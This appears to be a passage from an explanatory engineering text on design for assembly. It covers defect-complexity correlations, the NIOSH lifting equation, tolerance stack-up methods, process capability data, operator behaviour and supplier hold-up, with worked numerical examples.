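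Hinckley and Barkan compared complexity with defect records from Motorola and a disk-drive manufacturer, which covered tens of millions of parts and operations. Within each company, its correlation with defects per unit was above 0.95. Counts of parts or operations predicted defects poorly. The relation is a power law, which Genta, Galetto and Franceschini (2018), in *Product complexity and design of inspection strategies for assembly manufacturing processes*, write as

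$$\text{defects per unit} = \frac{C_f^{K}}{C}$$

where a company fits the constants *K* and *C* to its own defect history. The two companies had clearly different curves, and Hinckley and Barkan think that differences in processes and quality control are the likely reason. A designer can therefore use complexity to rank two designs for the same factory without any defect records, but needs that factory's history to forecast how many defects there will be. The two constants absorb everything about how carefully the crew works and how well the firm supervises it.

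A correlation of 0.95 is remarkably high for something that depends on people, and there are reasons to discount it a little. Hinckley and Barkan examined more than 50 possible relations, so the good fit could be partly luck. They also report that different teams using the same method produce consistent times, which is hard to reconcile with the Clemson students' estimates for the pen, where the highest was nearly twice the lowest. Subtracting 14 seconds from each of those two estimates leaves 30.89 and 9.64 seconds, so the resulting measures of complexity differ about threefold.

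Hinckley and Barkan advise designers to simplify and reduce operations rather than aim for the fewest parts. This advice is probably sounder than the exact correlation. In 240 assemblies that Stanford graduate students analysed, the average assembly time per part sometimes rose when the number of parts was close to the minimum. A designer who merges four simple parts into one awkward part lowers the part count but may not make the product easier to assemble.

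Later researchers have extended the formula more than they have tested it. According to Genta and colleagues, Shibata applied it to individual workstations assembling home audio products at Sony. Shibata concluded that time might not capture every source of defects and added a second factor for how easy the design is to assemble. For copiers, Su and colleagues replaced Sony's version of that factor with scores from 0 to 10, which six engineers gave on 11 criteria. This made the measure, which began as a sum of times from a chart, partly dependent on the engineers' judgement.

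Genta and colleagues fitted a new formula to the copier data and used it to predict defects in hardness-testing machines. In their formula, doubling either kind of complexity more than doubles the predicted defects. They did not count actual defects in the hardness testers, so they did not test the formula on these machines. They wanted a formula because a firm that makes only a few machines has too few defects for ordinary statistics, but having so few defects also makes it hard for the firm to check whether the formula is right.

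### An experiment with toy bolts

Correlations across products do not establish that changing a part's shape will change the number of faults. Wick and Bloswick (1998), in *Use of Ergonomics as a Quality Improvement Tool*, tested the effect of shape directly by having ten people bolt plastic pieces to a tray, using parts from a Meccano toy set. Some pieces were flat, which left the bolt easy to reach, while others were open boxes that got in the way of the right hand. In half the conditions, a guide on the underside of the tray positioned the nut.

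Each participant practised for an hour and returned the next day to do all four combinations, for ten minutes each. Wick and Bloswick filmed the participants' posture and recorded the electrical activity of muscles in the forearm and shoulder. Afterwards they measured the torque needed to loosen each bolt. Less than 16 inch-ounces counted as too loose, and more than 32 as too tight.

With the box in the way, people left a larger share of the bolts too loose (p < 0.001), completed fewer bolts (p < 0.001) and leaned further to the side (p = 0.002). The guide had less effect. It reduced the share of overtightened bolts (p = 0.023) and made people faster only when they had clear access. Wick and Bloswick could not tell whether the guide prevented misaligned nuts, probably its most obvious purpose, because they could measure misalignment only in the conditions without a guide.

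They also report that the box increased activity in the wrist muscles, but they divided each person's muscle activity by the number of bolts completed. The box reduced that number, so the result would have risen even if the muscles had worked no harder each minute. It is better read as a measure of effort per bolt than of strain on the worker.

Wick and Bloswick claim more broadly that reducing strain improves quality. Their six measures of posture, muscle activity and work rate together explained 90% of the variation in loose bolts. Only work rate was a significant predictor by itself, so the result may show little more than that obstructed bolts are both slow and hard to tighten. The experiment is still direct evidence that access affects the number of loose bolts, though it used only ten people and a toy. A design system could find such obstructions by checking whether a hand of a given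 size fits around each bolt. It would need data from people to predict the number of loose bolts.

### How much a person can lift

For injuries, the most developed stand-in for a human model is an equation from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). It gives a *recommended weight limit*, which Waters, in *Revised NIOSH lifting equation*, defines as the load that "nearly all healthy workers" could lift for up to about eight hours without an increased risk of low back pain from lifting. The calculation starts from 23 kg, the limit for an ideal two-handed lift, and reduces it with six multipliers:

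$$\text{RWL} = 23 \times HM \times VM \times DM \times AM \times FM \times CM$$

Ergoweb's *Ergonomics- Automotive Component Assembly Operation* describes a job that suits the equation. At PBM Industries in Michigan, workers loaded control arms, which are part of a car's suspension, onto a conveyor 1.04 m high. Each arm weighed 13.6 kg, one had to be loaded every 24 seconds, and the workers twisted by up to 90 degrees to move them. Back injuries were increasing. Ergoweb reports that the NIOSH equation confirmed the hazard but does not give the calculation or the horizontal distance, so the calculation below uses some assumed values.

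| Multiplier | What it depends on | Formula (cm or degrees) | Control arm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, HM | Distance of the hands from the ankles | 25 / *H* | 40 cm (assumed) | 0.625 |
| Vertical, VM | Height of the hands above the floor | 1 − 0.003 × (difference between *V* and 75) | 104 cm | 0.913 |
| Distance, DM | How far the load travels up or down | 0.82 + 4.5 / *D* | 40 cm (assumed) | 0.933 |
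| Asymmetry, AM | Angle of the load from straight ahead | 1 − 0.0032 × *A* | 90°, the worst case | 0.712 |
| Frequency, FM | Lifts per minute and hours of lifting | NIOSH table | 2.5 a minute, for more than two hours (hours assumed) | about 0.60 |
| Coupling, CM | Quality of the grip | NIOSH table | Good (assumed) | 1.00 |

The limit is 5.2 kg. Dividing the actual load by the limit gives the *lifting index*, here 2.6. An index above 1 means the load exceeds the recommended limit. The assumptions affect the number more than the conclusion. Without the reduction for frequency, the limit would still be only 8.7 kg. If the workers held each arm close to the body at the ideal height, without twisting, the frequency multiplier alone would reduce the limit to 13.8 kg.

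A 13.6 kg arm therefore uses up almost the whole allowance even in a perfect lift. Moving the containers would help but could not leave any real margin at that pace. The firm has to slow the line, make the arm lighter or have a machine lift it. Ergoweb's account recommends lifting devices, smaller trays and pallets at a better height. It lists greater safety among the benefits but gives no injury figures from after the change.

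Every input in the table is a distance, an angle, a rate or a grade of grip, and software could take most of these from a workstation layout. The constants contain the knowledge about people. A committee of experts convened by NIOSH in 1985 chose criteria for what healthy workers can lift, based on research on the mechanics of the spine, the energy that lifting uses and the loads people find acceptable. The result counts as a table on the four-level scale.

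That table covers a limited range of jobs. Waters excludes one-handed lifting, lifting while seated or in a cramped space, and lifting in temperatures well outside 19 to 26°C, which would rule out some factories in summer. He also calls the data on the equation's validity limited. In his foreword to the 2021 edition of Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg's *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation* (1994), NIOSH's director, John Howard, is more confident, writing that later studies validated the lifting index as a measure of risk. Howard is endorsing his own institute's equation, but the International Organization for Standardization also based a standard on it.

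### Whose reach and whose strength

Any limit on reach or force leaves some people out, including one set for "nearly all healthy workers." *Ergonomics by the Numbers* (Weber, 2009) quotes ergonomist Julia Greenwald, who says guidelines generally aim to keep the risk of injury low for 90% to 95% of industrial workers. Designing for everyone usually costs too much. The usual reference for reach is a woman at the 5th percentile, meaning that 5% of women have a shorter reach. If she can reach 25 inches, almost everybody else can reach a bin at that distance.

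The share of people a job excludes depends on who works there. A bin at 25 inches is out of reach for 5% of an all-female crew, but for only about 2.5% of a crew that is half men, if hardly any men have so short a reach. Several limits in one job exclude more people than any one of them, because the people who can't reach the bin aren't always the ones who can't push the connector all the way in. A design system can calculate these percentages from tables of body size and strength, but regulators and employers decide which population to use and how many people a job may exclude, so the designer needs those decisions as requirements.

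Whether a designer should use the low or high end of the strength table also depends on the feature. A snap fit has to close when a weak worker pushes it, but a key, which stops a part from going in the wrong way round, has to hold against a strong worker. If a designer used average strength for both, some workers might be unable to close the connector and others might be able to force it in backwards.

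### When people do not work as planned

Fixed limits are least reliable when people's behaviour changes during the job. The NIOSH frequency multiplier partly accounts for fatigue, but only in lifting. Wick and Bloswick's participants rested after every ten-minute trial, so their results can't show how many bolts the same people would leave loose in the seventh hour of a shift.

Attempts to predict how hard a job feels have had limited success. Santhi, Chakrabarti and Gurumoorthy (2009) point out in *A New Approach for Assemblability Assessment Using Time and Postural Analysis* that design-for-assembly tools usually ignore posture. They filmed six people fitting panels to a computer frame and had them rate the difficulty of each operation. The best of the five scores they tried, which combined arm posture with the ratio of fine to coarse movement, had a correlation of 0.528 with the ratings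 across 12 observations. The correlation was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

Digital human simulation is more elaborate. An engineer puts a jointed mannequin of a chosen size into the CAD model, and the software calculates what it can reach and how much load its joints carry. This lets a firm check a range of body sizes before it builds the workstation. But the result depends on the posture the software gives the mannequin, and real people's postures vary. Wick and Bloswick's participants held their upper arms at quite different angles even though they all used the same non-adjustable workstation. Until someone has compared a simulation's predictions with real workers doing the same job, it is safer to use the simulation to check reach and clearance than to predict strain or mistakes.

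Workers also take shortcuts. Suppose the control-arm factory installs a hoist that takes 30 seconds to lift each arm, while the line still needs an arm every 24 seconds. The workers can fall behind or lift by hand, which strains their backs as much as before. Predicting how many would lift by hand takes a response model, or a strategic model if the firm pays by the piece. But a designer can avoid most of that prediction by requiring the safe method to be at least as fast as the unsafe one, and can check this by looking up the two times in a table.

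Workarounds are harder to rule out in advance. If a key that prevents a part from being fitted backwards turns out slightly too tight, an assembler may file it down on every unit, which makes the job quicker but removes the protection. The designer can't estimate how long that shortcut would take without knowing that the key will be tight, but a supervisor can discover the problem by walking down the line and seeing the filings.

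## Setting tolerances that a workshop can hold

A key can fit too tightly even when its shape is right, if the peg is slightly too large or the slot slightly too small. No process makes two identical parts, so a drawing has to give each dimension a *tolerance*, the permitted deviation from its nominal value. A 20 mm peg with a tolerance of ±0.10 mm can measure anything from 19.90 to 20.10 mm. Without a tolerance, an inspector wouldn't know which pegs to reject, and the designer couldn't work out whether every peg would fit every slot.

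*Machinery's Handbook*, a standard reference for machinists, favours the broadest tolerance that still meets every requirement, because broad tolerances make parts easier and cheaper to produce. Suppose a lathe turns pegs whose diameters are normally distributed, with a mean of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 0.033 mm. A tolerance of ±0.10 mm rejects about 0.27% of the pegs, while a tolerance of ±0.05 mm rejects 13%. To avoid that waste, the shop has to take lighter cuts, buy a better machine or find a better machinist. The University of Florida's *EML2322L Tolerances*, a teaching guide, charts the tolerances that common processes achieve. Virtually any shop should manage the ordinary range for a process, but the tightest tolerances need "highly skilled operators" and equipment in excellent condition.

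### Measuring what a process can do

Engineers use two ratios to compare a tolerance with a process. Someone measures the dimension on a sample of parts and calculates the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ. If USL and LSL are the upper and lower limits on the drawing, then

$$C_p = \frac{USL - LSL}{6\sigma} \qquad\qquad C_{pk} = \min\left(\frac{USL - \mu}{3\sigma},\ \frac{\mu - LSL}{3\sigma}\right)$$

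Cp compares the width of the tolerance with the spread of the process, regardless of where the process is centred. Cpk uses the distance from the mean to the nearer limit, so it falls when the process runs off centre. With a tolerance of ±0.10 mm, the lathe has a Cp of 1. If its pegs average 20.05 mm instead of 20 mm, Cp is still 1 but Cpk drops to 0.5, and about 6.7% of the pegs are too thick.

Both ratios describe future parts only if the process is stable. Engineers check this by measuring small samples at intervals and plotting each sample's mean and range, a practice called statistical process control (SPC). The percentages also depend on the measurements following a normal distribution. Modern Machine Shop's *Breaking SPC Limitations Without Breaking Rules* points out that many machining measurements do not, though large customers often insist on analysing them as if they did.

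### A stack of four parts

Suppose four parts sit end to end in a product, each with a tolerance of ±0.10 mm on its length. The simplest way to find the tolerance on the total length is to add up the worst cases:

$$T_{\text{worst}} = 4 \times 0.10 = 0.40 \text{ mm}$$

Scholz (1995) notes in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review written at Boeing, that every assembly is certain to fit if every part meets its tolerance and the product can accept the worst-case total. The designer needs no statistics from the shop, though someone has to check every part, usually with a simple gauge. But if the product can accept a total of only ±0.20 mm, each part gets ±0.05 mm, and at that tolerance the lathe would waste 13% of its output.

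The statistical method, also called root-sum-square, takes advantage of the fact that long parts and short parts tend to cancel out:

$$T_{\text{stat}} = \sqrt{4 \times 0.10^2} = 0.20 \text{ mm}$$

Each part can therefore keep its ±0.10 mm. The gap between the worst case and the statistical sum grows with the number of parts. *A statistical approach for robust tolerance design* (2019) describes a stack of ten features in an Airbus frame. If ten tolerances were equal, the worst case would be more than three times the statistical sum.

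In return, the designer accepts some failures and makes several assumptions about the shop. If each length is normally distributed and centred on its nominal value, each tolerance equals three standard deviations, and the errors are independent, then about 0.27% of assemblies fall outside ±0.20 mm. That figure rises quickly if the processes drift off centre in the same direction:

| Processes running 0.05 mm long | Shift in total length | Assemblies outside ±0.20 mm |
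|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.27% |
| One | 0.05 mm | 1.2% |
| Two | 0.10 mm | 6.7% |
| Three | 0.15 mm | 23% |
| All four | 0.20 mm | 50% |

If two processes run long and two run short by the same amount, the shifts cancel and the failure rate returns to 0.27%. But if all four run long, reducing the spread does not help. Even if each process were so consistent that nearly every part passed inspection, half the assemblies would still be too long, because the average assembly length would equal the limit.

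Scholz considers it reasonable to assume that dimensions are independent when they come from different processes. The assumption is more doubtful when one product contains several parts from the same process, or when heat affects them all alike. Whitney's book *Mechanical Assemblies* opens its chapter on tolerances with a customer who asks why some parts are too big. The supplier replies that "we compensated" because it is hotter where he is.

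### Where machinists aim

Machinists can have a reason to aim for one side of the tolerance zone instead of its centre. A shaft that is slightly too thick can go back on the lathe, but one that is too thin is scrap. Whitney (2004), in *Variation in Assemblies*, says that operators stop as soon as the part enters the tolerance zone, from the high side if they are removing material and from the low side if they are adding it. Scholz writes that shifts in the mean are sometimes deliberate "because one prefers rework to scrap." A practitioner's column in Machine Design recommends aiming for the limit that leaves the most material on the part, partly for the same reason.

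The habit of leaving extra metal is especially awkward for a designer because its effects add up even when one dimension is subtracted from another. It makes shafts thick and holes narrow, and both reduce the clearance. Similarly, the four parts in the stack come out long, while the slot that holds them comes out short. A constant offset violates the statistical method's assumption that errors are centred, although the scatter around the offset may still be independent. The method relies on errors cancelling, and offsets with a common cause do not cancel.

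*A proposition of 3D inertial tolerancing to consider the statistical combination* (2010) calls the case in which every part is off centre in the same direction "unrealistic and pessimistic." That seems fair when the causes are unrelated, such as a worn tool on one machine and a badly set stop on another. It is less convincing if four machinists all dislike scrapping parts, because each may leave extra material that can still be removed, which would shift their parts in the same direction.

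It is uncertain how many operators stop cutting at the first acceptable size. *What Dimension Are You Shooting For?*, a column in Modern Machine Shop, reports that surprisingly many operators of computer-controlled machines aim for the middle of the tolerance, and suggests that those who choose their own targets probably do this. Hoopes (2008), in *Improving Producibility in Aerospace Engine Manufacturing*, also found operators at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney adjusting cuts to bring parts closer to nominal. The type of machine may explain the difference. On a hand-controlled machine, the operator approaches the final size gradually and can stop as soon as the part is acceptable, whereas a computer-controlled machine cuts to a programmed size that the operator then corrects. This evidence is testimony from experienced people, not a survey of measured parts, so a designer should ask how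 a particular shop works instead of assuming that its operators stop at the first acceptable size.

The columnist wants operators to stop aiming for the middle of the tolerance. A turned diameter grows as the tool wears, so he recommends starting near the low limit and letting the size drift across most of the tolerance before adjusting the machine. The recutting habit, by contrast, favours the high side. Over a tool's life the errors are roughly centred, but they are spread much more evenly than in a normal distribution. If each length in the four-part stack were equally likely to fall anywhere within ±0.10 mm, one assembly in twelve would fall outside ±0.20 mm, compared with about one in 370 under the usual assumptions.

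Operators can also overstate their own precision. Scholz cites a 1962 paper by Bender, who reported that production operators asked what tolerance they can hold usually give about two-thirds of the true spread. If the ±0.10 mm came from such an answer, the true figure would be ±0.15 mm, and 4.6% of the assemblies would fall outside ±0.20 mm even with every process centred. To correct for this, Bender multiplied the statistical sum by 1.5.

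A designer can allow for drift without predicting what any machinist will do. Scholz describes a formula that combines the two methods:

$$T = \eta \sum T_i + (1-\eta)\sqrt{\sum T_i^2}$$

Here η is the largest mean shift the designer expects, as a fraction of each part's tolerance. An η of 0 gives the statistical sum, and an η of 1 gives the worst case. For the four-part stack, 0.2 gives ±0.24 mm and 0.5 gives ±0.30 mm. The formula also requires the spread of each process to be narrow enough that the shifted parts still meet their own tolerances.

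A habit is represented in the calculation as a fixed number, which is the least detailed way to include human behavior. That number can't be derived from physics, and Scholz advises designers to agree on the limits with manufacturing staff.

### Where designers get capability data

Standard tolerance grades are the easiest place to start. ISO 286, an international standard for limits and fits, gives a tolerance for each combination of size and grade. For a 25 mm shaft, grade 7 allows a total range of 0.021 mm and grade 11 allows 0.13 mm. A design system can store the whole table, and engineers know roughly which grades turning, grinding or drilling can reach. But the table doesn't include how often a particular shop stays within the tolerance a designer permits.

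A company database of the means and standard deviations that the firm's own processes have produced should help designers set tolerances the workshop can hold. For *Process Capability Database Usage In Industry*, Tata and Thornton surveyed 29 people at 14 companies in the late 1990s about whether designers used such databases. They found that 93% of respondents had some kind of database and 85% wanted to use it to set better tolerances for new parts. Yet on average, respondents used capability data to check the design on only 14% of critical projects.

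Part of the trouble was that the average database covered only 24% of the parts a company made itself. Another problem was that manufacturing staff usually filed results by part number, while a designer wanted to know how precisely the firm could bore a hole of a certain size in aluminium. To find out, the designer had to know which existing parts contained a comparable hole.

Some manufacturing engineers kept designers out of the database because they expected them to misread the figures. Designers doubted the figures because the records often omitted the number of parts measured, the precision of the gauge and sometimes the date. Forty-four percent of respondents also cited a lack of incentives. One company that tracked use of its database found that people took credit for looking up data they had not used to improve their designs.

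The survey is small and old, and it went to people who already worked with these databases or were experts in the field, so it probably overstates how many firms had one. Its list of obstacles is still useful for anyone specifying a design system. Software could search thousands of badly indexed records far faster than a designer and wouldn't need a friendly interface, but it couldn't recover missing measurements or unrecorded gauge errors. When a database has no record of the exact feature, the user has to use the record of a similar one. Tata notes in *The Effective Use of Process Capability Databases for Design* that such substitutions add uncertainty, which the databases do not report to the user.

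Buying the data instead can be difficult. The National Academies' *Unit Manufacturing Processes* (1995) described precision and inspection data for real processes as "scarce and often proprietary." When parts come from outside firms, the suppliers' stated capabilities may also be unreliable.

If no record exists, the shop can make some parts and measure them. Gilsinn and Ling had a production shop make 21 copies of a test part on a vertical turning centre, then measured them on a coordinate measuring machine, which records the positions of points on a surface. They wanted to estimate the errors that the machine tool introduced, but a run of that size would give only a rough estimate of Cp. If 21 parts gave a Cp of 1.33, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.92 to 1.74, so the process might be unable to hold the tolerance or might hold it easily. With 100 parts, the interval would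 narrow to about 1.15 to 1.51.

Simulation can't yet replace a trial at the machine. *MillBill* (2026) warns that an AI-written machining plan may miss its tolerances there even if it meets them in simulation.

The conditions of the trial also affect its result. A contributor to *statistical process control for precision machining part*, a discussion on a quality engineers' forum, recommends measuring about 100 pieces, with the same batch of material and the same operator if possible. This is a sensible way to find out what the machine can do, but it excludes the differences between operators, which will return in production when the shift changes.

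### When inspectors disagree

Every capability figure includes some measurement error. Engineers divide it into *repeatability*, the scatter when one person measures the same part several times with the same gauge, and *reproducibility*, the difference between measurements by different people. To separate them, several people measure the same set of parts more than once, without seeing each other's readings.

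Random scatter does less damage to Cp than one might expect, because variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{parts}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{measurement}}^2$$

If six standard deviations of measurement error take up 30% of the tolerance, a process with a true Cp of 1.00 will appear to have a Cp of 0.96. Measurement error matters more for individual parts near a limit, where a good part can fail inspection and a bad one can pass.

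A consistent difference between inspectors is more harmful. Suppose an inspector holds the gauge at a slight angle and reads every length 0.02 mm too high. A machinist who trusts those readings will centre the process 0.02 mm too low, and the capability report will look perfect. If the same inspector checks all four parts in the stack, the errors add up even when the parts come from unrelated machines. The total comes out 0.08 mm short, and 3.6% of assemblies miss the limit instead of 0.27%.

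Hoopes lists positioning a gauge poorly and misreading it among the causes of machining errors at Pratt & Whitney. He proposed a wireless gauge that would send each reading straight to a computer. It would eliminate misreading and typing mistakes, but the operator would still have to position the gauge by hand.

### Fitting parts by hand

When no affordable process can hold the tolerance that a product needs, the firm can accept the variation and correct for it during assembly.

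*Selective assembly* means measuring parts and matching them. Whitney's example is the valves and lifters in a car engine, where statistical tolerancing can't achieve the required clearance. He explains the procedure with shafts and bearings: a worker measures a shaft and, if it is slightly large, picks a slightly large bearing. If the shafts and bearings each vary by ±0.010 mm, pairing them at random lets the clearance vary by up to ±0.020 mm. Sorting each kind into four equal size ranges and pairing parts from matching ranges reduces that to ±0.005 mm, without more precise machining.

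Selective assembly works for long only if the shop makes about as many large shafts as bearings with large holes. The recutting habit upsets that balance because it makes shafts large and bearing holes small, so thick shafts pile up with no bearings to fit them. A designer who plans on selective assembly therefore needs to know what sizes both processes are centred on.

A *shim* is a thin piece of material that fills a gap. If the assembler measures the gap left by the four-part stack and picks the closest shim from a set in 0.05 mm steps, the remaining error is at most 0.025 mm plus any measurement error, however far off the parts were. The designer has to make the stack deliberately short, because a shim can't correct one that is too long. Shimming adds assembly time to each unit, and a replacement part may need a different shim.

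Whitney also describes *functional build*, in which engineers accept that a process is off centre and adjust the mating parts to fit. They often do this when each part comes from a single die, since the offset stays much the same from part to part. They then monitor Cp instead of Cpk, because only the spread matters.

These methods require different amounts of skill. A machine could measure and sort shafts, but filing a part until it fits depends on a person's judgement about when to stop. Assembly can also introduce errors that a tolerance stack leaves out. Quality Magazine describes a factory where workers sometimes pushed on a door hard enough to bend it out of tolerance, even when its components were the right size. Large manufacturers have such problems too. *Hardware Variability Corrective Action in Boeing 777 Final Assembly* (Gayer, 1998) is a thesis on how one aircraft line dealt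 with variation.

### Whose capability is it?

An engineer can treat capability as a measured property of a process, like the stiffness of a steel. The measured σ already includes the variation that operators contribute, so the formulas need no separate term for people. On this view, a design system needs only a table of σ and μ for each process to calculate the tolerance stack, and doesn't need to know whether the machinist is careful, tired or about to retire.

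The opposing view is that a capability figure describes one workforce and holds only while its training, staffing and incentives stay the same. Gear Technology's *The Usual Suspects* advises designers to understand the capability of both their technology and their people, and notes that the "ace operator" will sometimes be on vacation.

Hoopes provides the best evidence for this view. On the lathes he studied, the program stopped after each cut so that the operator could measure the part and type in a correction. Some corrections were necessary because the tolerance was too tight for the machine or the alloy was hard to cut. A program set to remove 0.010 inches might consistently remove only 0.008. But operators also made corrections to keep engineers away. If the measurements on a statistical process control (SPC) chart showed a trend or crossed a control limit, the process stopped and engineers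 got involved, even if the parts were still within tolerance. Operators avoided this by keeping the final dimensions close to nominal.

The machines kept no record of these corrections, so the chart showed the combined result of the machine and an unknown amount of human intervention. Hoopes concluded that the chart did not meaningfully measure the health of the machining process. The corrections also caused mistakes, and data entry errors were the plant's largest source of scrap, rework and repair costs. His account comes from watching and talking to operators at one plant, and the thesis disguises the company's figures, so it can't show how much of the measured capability was due to the corrections.

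If the firm stopped sending an engineer when the chart showed a trend, operators would have less reason to intervene, and the measured σ could rise even with the same machines, drawings and crew. A design system can use last month's σ without modelling the operators as long as last month's rule still applies. To forecast the rise under the new rule, it would need a model of how operators respond, and arguably one that treats them as acting strategically.

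The more people correct a process while it runs, the more its capability depends on them as well as on the equipment. The capability of an injection-moulding machine that runs unattended overnight is mostly a property of the equipment, while that of an old lathe that stops after every cut depends partly on the operator. A firm can find out how much the operator contributes by logging the corrections, as Hoopes's wireless system would, and calculating what the machine would have produced without them.

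A design system can also allow a margin for drift. If the processes in the four-part stack had a Cp of 1.33 rather than 1, a drift of 0.05 mm in one process would put about 0.13% of assemblies outside the limit instead of 1.2%. If all four processes drifted by 0.05 mm in the same direction, half the assemblies would fail with either Cp.

Preventing a shared drift is easier than predicting it. The Modern Machine Shop columnist wants the production documents to specify a target size for every dimension that operators may adjust, so that operators do not have to choose one. A designer could supply those targets with the drawing. But an instruction may not be enough. Hoopes warns that manual corrections were so ingrained at Pratt & Whitney that telling operators to stop would not end them. Where the machine can hold the tolerance unaided, he recommends rewriting the program so that the machine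 no longer pauses between cuts.

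## Matching the design to what suppliers can and will make

Pratt & Whitney could rewrite the programs on its own lathes. A firm that buys its parts usually can't do that, because its suppliers run the machines, employ the operators and keep the measurement records. Most manufacturers are in this position for many of their parts. The most successful Japanese car companies designed and made as little as 30% of the components in their cars, according to Fine and Whitney's *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?* (1996).

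A designer therefore relies on facts about other firms, often without noticing. Suppose a company plans to build 2,000 small pumps a year, each with an aluminium housing:

| What the designer relies on | In the pump | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sizes | A cover cut from 3 mm sheet | Local merchants sell that alloy only in other thicknesses |
| Machines | A housing 600 mm long | The nearest shops' machines can cut only 500 mm |
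| Precision | A bore held to ±0.01 mm | The shop can do this only on its one grinder |
| Minimum order | 4,000 special screws a year | The screw maker sells no fewer than 20,000 |
| Lead time | Castings in six weeks | The foundry has a 20-week queue |
| Continued existence | A seal that the pump will need for ten years | The seal maker closes or drops the product |
| Willingness to quote | Someone who wants a small, awkward job | Nobody replies |

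Suppliers' stock sizes, machines and precision change slowly, so a design system can look them up much as it looks up a handling time. A minimum order is also easy to store, and its effect is easy to calculate. If the special screws cost ten cents each and the company must buy 20,000 but uses only 4,000, it pays $2,000, or 50 cents for each screw it uses.

Lead times are less fixed than they look, because a supplier may shorten them for a customer it wants to keep. Whether the supplier will quote at all, or still be in business in ten years, depends on decisions its owners haven't made yet.

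### Choosing and approving a supplier

The usual procedure starts with the *make-or-buy decision*. In *Is The Make/Buy Decision a Core Competence?*, Whitney (2004) advises firms to buy what they can't make and what others make better or more cheaply, and to make what matters most to the customer or to the company's own technical memory. He and Fine distinguish two kinds of dependence on suppliers. A firm dependent for *capacity* could make the part but prefers to use someone else's machines, while a firm dependent for *knowledge* could not make it.

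Fine and Whitney use the example of the half shaft, which connects a car's transmission to a front wheel. One American car company made half shafts for itself and for competitors. Its American customer gave it basic requirements, such as torque. Its Japanese customer also gave it a detailed set of tests. If a design failed one, the customer's engineers led the supplier to an answer they already knew, because they made similar shafts themselves. A buyer with that knowledge can check most of what a supplier tells it, while the American customer had to take more on trust.

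Next the buyer sends out a *request for quotation* with the drawing, quantity and delivery dates, and suppliers reply with bids. The bids show only that suppliers want the job, since a shop that is short of work has a reason to accept a tolerance it has never held. Buyers exaggerate too. A contact of Fine and Whitney's in the machine tool industry described a customer who demanded "impossible" accuracy, believing that this would maximise quality even if the supplier fell short. A supplier who knows this habit will not take the tolerances on the drawing literally.

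A *capability study* replaces the claim with measurements. The supplier makes a batch, measures it and calculates Cp and Cpk. This tests the process, but the buyer has to trust the supplier about how it made the batch and which parts it measured. Suppose a shop makes 35 parts, leaves out the five furthest from the average and reports genuine measurements of the other 30. A process with a true Cp of 1.00 will then appear to have a Cp of about 1.4, enough to pass the common requirement of 1.33.

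In a *first-article inspection*, someone measures every dimension on one of the first parts from the production tooling and compares it with the drawing. This catches a misread drawing or a mould cut to the wrong size, but measuring one part reveals almost nothing about how much the parts vary. If a tenth of the parts are out of tolerance on some dimension, the first article will still pass on that dimension nine times in ten.

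*Production part approval*, a car-industry procedure, comes closest to testing whether a supplier can make the part in quantity. The supplier runs its actual production line at the intended rate, typically for at least 300 consecutive parts. It then sends the buyer measurements, material test results and a description of the process. The buyer still has to trust that the supplier will use the same process and raw materials next year, or will at least report any change.

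Sampling later deliveries gives some protection against unreported changes. If 2% of the parts in a large delivery are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The buyer has to pick the sample, for the same reason as in the capability study.

Finally, the buyer may approve a *second source* by taking another supplier through the same steps. This also tests the drawing. If the new supplier follows it exactly and the parts don't work, the original supplier probably knew something that the designer never wrote down. The buyer can't easily test whether the two suppliers will fail together. If each has a 5% chance of being unable to deliver in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If both buy their material from the same mill, that chance could be close to 5%.

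A buyer can also adjust the detail in a drawing to suit the supplier. According to Fine and Whitney, Toyota gave trusted suppliers a range of design goals and left the details to them, but gave unfamiliar suppliers detailed drawings. In some cases, it took Toyota 20 years to bring the supplier of a single item to the point where most purchases relied on design goals instead of detailed drawings. A design system could produce either, but someone would have to tell it which suppliers Toyota trusted, because it couldn't work that out from the part.

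### Capability and conduct

Supplier capability is what an outside firm can make, to what precision, in what quantity and by when. A buyer can measure most of it and record it in a table, which stays useful until the supplier's equipment or staff change. Supplier conduct is what the firm chooses to do with that capability. The firm may overstate its precision to win an order, make a larger customer's parts first when it is busy, or raise its price once the buyer has no other source.

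Purchasing departments keep records of suppliers' conduct, such as the percentage of deliveries that arrived on time, but those percentages depend on the buyer's position as well as on the supplier. A shop that delivered 98% of orders on time when it had idle machines may do much worse after a customer ten times the buyer's size places an order. Unlike the stiffness of steel, a supplier's conduct can also change because the designer relies on it. Specifying a part that only one shop can make gives that shop a reason to charge more for it.

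Economists call this kind of trap *hold-up*, and Whitney wants firms to ask before outsourcing, "Are we creating a future holdup situation?" Fine and Whitney warn that a supplier paid to develop special production equipment may exploit its position as the only source, or repackage the customer's private knowledge for other firms. Suppliers can also replace their customers. American electronics firms first outsourced putting components on circuit boards to Japanese firms, which went on to develop components and then whole products, and eventually displaced the American firms.

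To predict such conduct, a system needs a strategic model. A supplier's decision depends on what it wants, what else it could do with its machines and what it expects the buyer to do in response. A designer can often manage without the prediction, though, because it is enough to know how bad the conduct could get. For a price rise, a rough limit is

$$\Delta p_{\max} = (p_2 - p_1) + \frac{S}{Q}$$

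where *p*₁ is the present price, *p*₂ is the price from the next-best supplier, *S* is the total cost of switching and *Q* is the number of parts still to buy. Above that limit, the buyer saves money by leaving.

Suppose the pump has a moulded cover that costs $2.00, and another supplier would charge $2.10. A new mould costs $60,000, approving the new supplier costs $20,000, and the company needs 100,000 more covers. The present supplier could raise its price by up to $0.90 before the company would do better to switch. If the company would also lose $200,000 of profit while it waited for the new mould, the supplier could raise its price by up to $2.90, which would more than double it.

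Contracts and second sources reduce these terms. If the company owns the mould and the contract lets it take the mould elsewhere, it doesn't have to buy another, and the limit falls by $0.60. With a second moulder already approved and equipped, the limit is only the $0.10 difference in price. That protection costs $80,000 in advance, nearly as much as the supplier could have extracted if there were no delay. A second source is therefore worth having mainly when an interruption would be expensive. A designer can get some of this protection for much less by using a catalogue part that several firms already make.

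Buyers sometimes respond by making the part themselves. *Make or Buy Decisions and Investments in New Process Technology* (2020) finds that buyers are more likely to invest in their own new process when a supplier's equipment is specialised. The new process makes the part for less than the supplier charges.

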